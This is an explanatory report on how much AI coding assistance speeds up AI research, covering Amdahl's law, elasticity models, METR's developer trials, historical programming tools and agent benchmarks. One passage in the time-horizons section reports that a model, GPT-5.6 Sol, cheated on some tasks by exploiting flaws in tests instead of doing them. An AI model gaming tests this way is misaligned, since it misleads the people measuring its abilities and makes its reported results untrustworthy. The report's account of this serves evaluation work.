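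## How much faster does faster coding speed up research as a whole?

Before full automation, the speed-up depends on how much of a research project AI makes faster. If AI makes coding ten times as fast but everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by far less than ten times.

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate the gain is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs in which only some of the steps can be divided among several processors.

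Suppose that a project used to take one unit of time, and that people spent a share f of it on coding. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the coding now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole project takes (1 − f) + f/s. The overall speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, so the overall speedup S is 1.56. Even if coding becomes instantaneous, S only rises to 1.67. If coding takes 80% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, S is 3.57. Once AI has made a task several times as fast, speeding up other tasks helps much more than speeding up the same one further.

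For the same reason, a rough estimate of s is often good enough. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13. If coding takes 40% of the time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.59. The value of f matters more, but there is little evidence for it beyond impressions like those of Owen's interviewees, who said that engineering takes up most of their time.

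AI could also take over work besides coding without being good at research. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka lists tasks such as launching experiments, fixing minor problems with them, looking for bugs, spotting odd results in the data, and alerting researchers when a run goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time and, like coding, are fairly easy to train AI to do. Paleka concludes that AI's ability to do research by itself is a poor guide to how quickly a lab is speeding up.

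Suppose coding and chores together make up 70% of the work, and AI makes them ten times as fast. Research then goes 2.7 times as fast, even though people still choose every experiment. Researchers also find out sooner whether an idea works. But Paleka's title is too strong, because the work AI can't do still limits the speedup. In this example, research could never go more than 3.3 times as fast, which may be enough for the modest version of the argument but not for the strong one.

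### Doing more of what has become cheap

People do more of a task when it becomes faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. A researcher who can't tell which of eight designs is best might once have spent a week thinking about it and then built one. If coding is fast, they can build and test all eight, provided they have enough compute.

The benefit of faster coding depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the tasks are perfect complements and faster coding doesn't help at all, just as extra wheels don't help a bicycle factory that has run out of frames.

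Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a general formula for people who divide their time as productively as they can. With σ as the elasticity, it is:

S = ((1 − f) + f × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 this formula is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes S = s^f. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier examples.

| Elasticity | f = 0.4, s = 10 | f = 0.4, s without limit | f = 0.8, s = 10 |
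|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.56 | 1.67 | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 4.87 |
| 1 | 2.51 | No limit | 6.31 |
| 2 | 4.60 | No limit | 8.20 |

At an elasticity of 1, researchers still spend 40% of their time on coding and produce ten times as much code, which multiplies their output by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. At an elasticity of zero, they have no use for that much code, so they cut coding to about 6% of their time and spend the rest on other work. In this model, the gains from faster coding have a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher.

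A high elasticity can also make AI look more useful than it is. In these formulas, f is the share of time that a task took before AI, but people usually observe how they spend their time now. Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He seems to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but the reviews are worth less to him than a second day's work, because he would never have spent all day on them without ChatGPT. He guesses that most of his own gains are of this kind.

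METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

- Uplift on old tasks: the old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
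- Uplift on new tasks: the new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- Uplift in value: this lies between the other two, at about 41% if the elasticity is 1.

The gap grows as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easier. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates of how much human effort AI-assisted code would have required. It treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

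People's own estimates show the same gap. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

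### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate from this figure, rather than from people's impressions, how much more productive the extra code would make a researcher. He uses "an uplift of 2" to mean that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

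He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. With an elasticity of 1, uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Other elasticities give nearly the same answer, as these results from Kwa's model show.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
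|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If coding can't easily stand in for other work, researchers will move their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extraordinarily fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If coding is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly because the increase in code happens to be close to eightfold.

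The model also provides some evidence against applying Amdahl's law strictly, which means assuming an elasticity of zero. Under that assumption, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, because any more code would be useless without more of their other work. Kwa considers elasticities below about 0.5 implausible, since they would require Anthropic's staff to code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding. This argument assumes that researchers use their time well. If they write code because it is fun or because colleagues notice it, they could produce eight times as much at any elasticity.

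In another model, Kwa assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, which lowers uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. He also considers that AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR experiment, developers' completed changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a factor of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, lowers uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

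Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush says that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. In Kwa's simplest model, that would mean an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush also doubts that the figure covers the right people, and Kwa concedes that Anthropic's research would have sped up less if the extra code came mainly from staff who don't do research.

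Kwa's result also depends heavily on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. He chose half because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If the share were a third, even eight times as much perfectly good code would give an uplift of only 2 at an elasticity of 1. If it were a quarter, the uplift would be about 1.7. An uplift above 2 is quite plausible, but the code figures can't establish it without better data on what the code is for and how researchers spend their time.

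### From one person's uplift to faster progress

Even if we measured accurately how much AI speeds up one researcher, we wouldn't know how fast the models improve, because some of the gain is lost at each step in between.

Reviewing code can use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and a colleague needs one hour to review every five hours of that work, or 3.2 hours in total. If AI lets the researcher produce ten times as much code in those 16 hours, the code needs 32 hours of review. If colleagues are equally productive, everyone has 32 hours of reviewing to fit into the remaining 24 hours of the week. The laboratory must let AI do some of the reviewing, accept code that nobody has read, or produce less code.

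Waiting for experiments reduces the speedup further. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, and a typical project used to involve six weeks of work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. The project now takes 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 weeks instead of 10, so it finishes 1.56 times as fast. Researchers can start something else while they wait, but only if the laboratory has enough compute to run more experiments at once.

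Teams may also duplicate each other's work more often, because starting a project now takes so little work. If a tenth of the projects now repeat what another team has done, the laboratory's useful output is about 1.4 times what it was, instead of 1.56. Finally, if half of the yearly improvement comes from larger training runs, as in the hypothetical laboratory from earlier, the models improve only 1.2 times as fast as before.

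These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory would try to reduce each loss, perhaps by using AI to catch bugs before an expensive run. But the example shows how coding ten times as fast could make each researcher 2.5 times as productive and still speed up research as a whole by a factor of only 1.2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) treats such chains more formally. The acceleration depends on how strongly each quantity responds to the one before it, and these responses multiply. If each quantity rises by half the percentage of the one before it, a 10% rise shrinks to 1.25% after three steps. One weak step can hold back the whole chain even if the others are strong.

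The difference between uplift and acceleration may also explain why Kwa's estimate is higher than Anthropic's. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was well short of a doubling. Using a conversion from Greenblatt that accounts for compute, Kwa finds that a researcher uplift of 2.83 would make research as a whole only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

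### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* forecasts far larger speed-ups than these. Its median estimates imply that people would need well over a century to get from the systems of early 2025 to superintelligence without AI's help or extra compute. It shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 once there is a superhuman coder, by 25 once there is a superhuman AI researcher, and eventually by 2,000.

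In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman objects that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, research can't go 25 times as fast if more than 4% of the work continues at its old pace, or 2,000 times as fast if more than 0.05% does. Newman expects some of the many activities in AI research to take much longer to automate than others.

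The forecasters anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI system that was poor at running experiments but extremely good at choosing them. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, much better choices could more than double the pace of progress. This is a fair point, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, and a well-chosen experiment can make other work unnecessary. Newman replies that AI research involves too many separate activities for excellence at one to make up for weakness at all the others. He also expects AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it can run them, so better choices wouldn't help much early on.

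Greenblatt replied that, on his strict reading of the milestones, a superhuman coder by definition leaves no difficult engineering tasks, and a superhuman AI researcher leaves no difficult research tasks. Newman gave an example of 200 activities, ten of which AI does little to help with. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. Greenblatt answered that a superhuman AI researcher would also run 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it were no better than people at those ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, raising the limit to 3,000 times.

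Newman accepted this. Amdahl's law is therefore a weak argument against large speed-ups after full automation, although scarce compute could still prevent them. But the strict reading also makes the milestones harder to reach, and Newman's remaining doubt was about how long reaching them would take.

The law still applies to the superhuman coder, since people still do the rest of the research. Greenblatt conceded this, though he wasn't sure it would make a huge difference. Whether it does depends on the elasticity. Suppose coding is half of the work and becomes 30 times as fast, while AI helps with nothing else. At an elasticity of 1, research becomes 5.5 times as fast, slightly more than *AI 2027* assumed. At 0.5, the lowest value Kwa considers plausible, it becomes 2.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding could not make it more than 4 times as fast.

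## What do past programming tools and today's coding assistants suggest?

How much research speeds up when coding gets faster depends on quantities that nobody has measured well inside an AI company. There is more evidence from outside these companies. Programming tools have improved many times since the 1950s, and researchers have recently followed thousands of ordinary developers as they adopted AI assistants. Both kinds of evidence help show how much of a gain in coding carries over to finished work.

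### From FORTRAN to automatic differentiation

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote instructions specific to one machine. Backus (1976), who led the IBM team behind the programming language FORTRAN, recalled that they had to squeeze their programs and data into a tiny memory and use every trick they could think of to make a program run fast enough to justify the cost of the computer. FORTRAN's compiler removed much of this work by translating formulas and simple commands into machine instructions.

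In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus says a computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the total cost. In 1954 his team predicted that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging and more than halve the cost of solving a problem. By 1957 the team expected it to reduce coding and debugging by more than four-fifths.

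Programmers adopted FORTRAN quickly. *Properties and Performance of FORTRAN Systems I and II* (1958) reports that after a year and a half it probably produced over half of the instructions for some sixty installations of IBM's 704 computer. One early user later estimated that it cut the combined cost of staff and machine time for programming, compiling and debugging by a factor of 2.5. If that work made up three-quarters of a computing centre's costs, the total fell by a factor of about 1.8. This comparison soon meant little, because programmers began to write larger and more complex programs.

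Later high-level languages also automated chores such as keeping track of memory. By 1986, according to the computer scientist Fred Brooks, most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. It is hard to say whether this sped up software progress, because there was no good measure of it. There was certainly much more software, partly because scientists and engineers could now write programs without specialising in programming.

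Shared libraries saved people from writing code that someone else had already written. FORTRAN II let programmers compile parts of a program separately. As *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026) explains, a scientist with a good routine for some calculation could then give a colleague the file for that routine instead of the whole program. Open-source software extended this kind of sharing to operating systems, databases and web servers. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. This cost estimate gives little indication of how much faster software improved.

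Machine-learning frameworks are the closest precedent, because they removed work from AI research itself. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error. Researchers often used to derive formulas for this by hand, turn them into code and check for mistakes, and they had to redo some of this work whenever they changed the network's design. Frameworks such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch use automatic differentiation. They break the network into simple operations whose derivatives they already have, then combine those derivatives using the chain rule from calculus. To try a new design, a researcher now only has to write the code for the network itself.

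This must have saved a great deal of time, but there seems to be no good measurement of how much. AI progress also made no obvious jump that could be credited to the frameworks. Deep learning's best-known breakthrough came in 2012, when the AlexNet network won an image-recognition contest using graphics-chip code written by one of its creators, Alex Krizhevsky. Google released TensorFlow three years later. Since then AI research has also had far more compute, money and people, so the frameworks' contribution is hard to isolate.

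These tools may have helped researchers even though progress didn't jump. If a useful new tool appears every few years, the gains are already part of the normal pace of progress, which might have slowed without them as the easier ideas ran out. An AI assistant that helped researchers about as much as PyTorch did might only keep progress on its old trend. To speed it up, the assistant would have to help more than new tools usually do.

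### Brooks and the difficulty that remains

Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) why he expected new tools to bring smaller gains than the old ones. He separated the accidental difficulty of software, which comes from how people currently produce it, from the essential difficulty, which comes from the problem the software has to solve.

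Having to write a payroll program in machine code is an accidental difficulty, which a better language removes. But someone still has to decide what the program should do when an employee changes jobs halfway through a month or a manager approves overtime late. These decisions are just as hard in any language, and the program is wrong unless someone makes them correctly.

Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. His reasoning resembles Amdahl's law. Removing every accidental difficulty can't make the work ten times as productive unless those difficulties take up more than nine-tenths of the effort. He thought earlier tools had already removed too much of the accidental difficulty for such a gain.

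The history of FORTRAN fits his account. In the mid-1950s, working out a general plan for solving a problem was often a small job compared with coding it. As tools reduced the coding, planning became a larger share of the remaining work, so the next tool had less coding left to remove.

Brooks did see ways to reduce the essential difficulty. Companies could buy existing software instead of building their own, show users a quick prototype to find out what they really wanted, or develop great designers. He also thought expert systems, a form of AI that applies rules collected from specialists, could give inexperienced programmers some of the best programmers' knowledge.

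In AI research, much of the essential difficulty lies in deciding which idea to test and what the results mean. Brooks's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a system that only writes code can help research only so much. But he ruled out a tenfold gain, and the modest version of the argument relies on smaller gains. His distinction also doesn't imply that only people can do the essential work.

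### METR's two trials

Early experiments with AI assistants used small, self-contained tasks. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, took 56% less time. But few developers spend most of their time writing basic web servers, and a model's training data probably includes many similar programs.

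*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested AI on real work instead. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, of about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Those allowed to use it mostly worked in the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

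The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast, but they were working only about 0.84 times as fast. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning specialists 38%.

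The slowdown result is now dated, because the models are several generations old. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and the projects were difficult for AI, with 1.1 million lines of code on average and strict standards for new contributions. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other settings or to later models. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant today, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from staff surveys.

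In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers completed over 800 tasks (METR 2026). For the ten who had also been in the first trial, AI reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

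These figures are hard to interpret because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it.

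Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said more confidently that recent models caused "material acceleration".

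An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions that deliberately favoured large gains, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. This is only a scenario, since nobody can observe how the missing tasks would have gone, but it suggests that correcting for these gaps alone wouldn't easily turn METR's results into a doubling of speed.

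### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company didn't limit their spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

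In early 2025, each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company during that time. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 by April 2026.

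The true effect could be higher or lower than that. The comparison removes anything that affects everyone in the same month, which may include part of the benefit when the whole company starts using a better model at once. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more, which would inflate the estimate. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18% over the whole period, but neither was clearly distinguishable from zero.

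People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased by more than pull requests overall, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. However, these figures don't measure how valuable the added code was.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but by the main estimate, AI had raised developers' output by only about 50%. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7.

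Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
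| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how easy the code will be to maintain. The company has removed a bottleneck if the unread code turns out to be sound, but otherwise it has only postponed some of the work.

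Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (where projects keep their code) created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects. A frontier laboratory has both new and old code, so AI may help a lot with a short program written for one experiment, but less with the software that keeps a large training run going.

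He and his colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was so favourable to AI. That seems right for ordinary software companies, but AI developers may well do better, since they get new models earlier and can train them on their own code.

### From code to released software

More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first lines of code to the release of a new version. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools, and compared three generations of coding assistants: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task by themselves.

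They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. A comparison with people in the same year would have been less reliable, because many were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
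|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With all three generations together, commits (recorded changes) rose by 180% and projects by 50%. Releases rose by only 30%, a figure that excludes autonomous agents because they can't make releases themselves.

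People often start using a new tool just as they get busier, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting change after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, but rose by about 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if it were all bias, it would explain only a small part of the rise that followed the adoption of AI agents.

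Counting releases probably understates the gain in finished work. A team that releases monthly may keep to that schedule and put more into each version. The effect on releases also grew gradually, and some of the extra code may not have reached users within 30 weeks. However, the averages give an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time professional. Working with agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter.

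Demirer and colleagues also used the autocomplete results to estimate how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which in their model means that unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. Kwa considered values below about 0.5 implausible for Anthropic's researchers, but the two figures measure different things. Kwa's model lets researchers move their time to whatever work has become most useful, whereas Demirer and colleagues hold the effort at later stages fixed. They also call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it to just one tool.

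The same model shows that agents do more than speed up the writing of code. If they affected only lines of code, as autocomplete does, the number of files changed could have risen by no more than 59%. It rose by 187%, and commits and pull requests also rose by much more than the model predicted. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly with later stages, and that the human bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product.

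Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before coding agents arrived, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The added apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them.

### How far the comparison holds

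Code counts give the strongest support for treating AI as another programming tool. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but that this had raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. In Demirer's study, developers who worked with agents changed about 8.4 times as many lines as before, close to the eightfold increase in merged code that Anthropic reported. But they opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests and made 1.2 times as many releases.

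Those figures are well below Kwa's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic counted code that had already been merged, while Demirer and colleagues counted all changed lines, including many that may have been worth little. Anthropic's staff are also full-time professionals with unusually good tools. Still, the results for open-source developers show that the amount of code can rise eightfold while finished work increases by a fairly small amount.

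The comparison is weaker as a forecast of what AI will eventually do. A compiler translates a program and may report an error, but a person has to work out what went wrong, fix it and try again. An AI agent can do those steps too, and can also start an experiment and watch for problems. New programming languages didn't reduce this work, so we can't use the gains from earlier tools to estimate how much of it AI can save.

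AI tools also improve much faster than earlier programming tools did. FORTRAN users waited years for a substantially better compiler. Demirer and colleagues found that for the first people to adopt GitHub's autocomplete in 2022, when its underlying model stayed the same, the gain didn't grow after an initial spike. For early adopters of Claude Code in 2025, the gain rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that better models caused most of the later growth. A study by He and colleagues is less conclusive, because the developers it followed were using AI more heavily at the same time as new models arrived, and it couldn't separate the two effects. Either way, an estimate of AI's usefulness goes out of date much sooner than one for a compiler did.

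Another difference is that earlier tools helped programmers without replacing any of them. A company that wanted twice as many programs eventually needed more people to plan them, however good FORTRAN became. With AI, a company can hand over an entire step, as the company in He's study did with much of its reviewing. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer thinks the remaining bottlenecks partly reflect ways of working that predate AI, and that companies could use smaller teams and move people to the later stages. But once a company hands over one step, the next step becomes the bottleneck.

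The flat use of new apps is a poor guide to AI research, because an AI laboratory doesn't need to attract customers to benefit from its experiments. If faster coding produces a better training method, the laboratory can use it in its next model straight away. The shortage of reviewers is more relevant. Someone still has to check that an experiment tested what it was supposed to, and an unnoticed mistake can send later research in the wrong direction.

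## Which parts of AI research can AI agents already do?

In 2026 an AI agent could speed up a piece of training code far more than a skilled person could in a day. At OpenAI, agents could monitor most training runs unaided but couldn't finish most half-day research tasks without help. This unevenness comes partly from the models and partly from the tests, which only cover work that someone can set up, time and score.

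### The same tasks for people and agents

In 2024 METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks for both human experts and AI agents. One task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model without changing the program's results. Another was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. Each task had an automatic score, so METR could compare people and agents directly.

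Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. One agent wrote a kernel (a small program that does a calculation on a graphics chip) that was faster than any of the experts' kernels. But agents gained much less from extra time, probably because they learned less from what they had already tried.

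The scores are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones METR tested. The difference in how people and agents use extra time is still relevant, because METR found something similar in 2026. RE-Bench also left out much of a researcher's job. METR had already chosen the problems, made sure that a person could make progress on them in eight hours, and decided what would count as success.

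### Time horizons up to 2026

Time horizons put models from different years on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The tasks included those in RE-Bench, those in a larger set of software tasks, and 66 that take a person one to 30 seconds.

| Model | Year | Time horizon at 50% success |
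|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

Estimates of the same model's time horizon can differ. Anthropic, for instance, estimates about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also says that horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every four.

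METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are long enough to test models at that level. These estimates then depend mostly on how rarely a model fails at shorter tasks. If each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, as METR found for earlier models, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at about 91% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon at about 95%. A few faulty tasks or lucky runs could hide that difference.

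Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. On the same assumption as before, those horizons correspond to success rates of 89% and 99% on one-hour tasks, so rescoring about one attempt in ten could raise the estimate from a day and a half of skilled work to nearly seven working weeks.

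Even an exact time horizon would apply only to tidy tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains that METR rated how messy its longer tasks were on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks also didn't require working with other people. METR found fairly consistent results across its more and less messy tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but it had no very messy tasks to check.

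### Making a training run faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

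This is a large improvement in a year, on work that AI companies really do. But the speed-up depends on the starting code, since inefficient code is easier to speed up. The comparison with people also covers less than a day's work, and RE-Bench showed that short comparisons can mislead. A team with a month might speed up the code by much more than 4 times.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test of the same skill. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. Training is now 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% per improvement.

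The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR used the contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by agents. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how much work each step took. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

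METR then had AI models work on the code by themselves, spending up to $10,000 per run on compute and the models' running costs. They started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, when the volunteers had already found most of the easy gains. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, people would have found a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

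METR's new measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI system is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which is enough to pay a person for about 22 hours. METR values the total human effort in the contest at around $250,000. As on RE-Bench, agents did better than people with small budgets, but people gained more from large ones.

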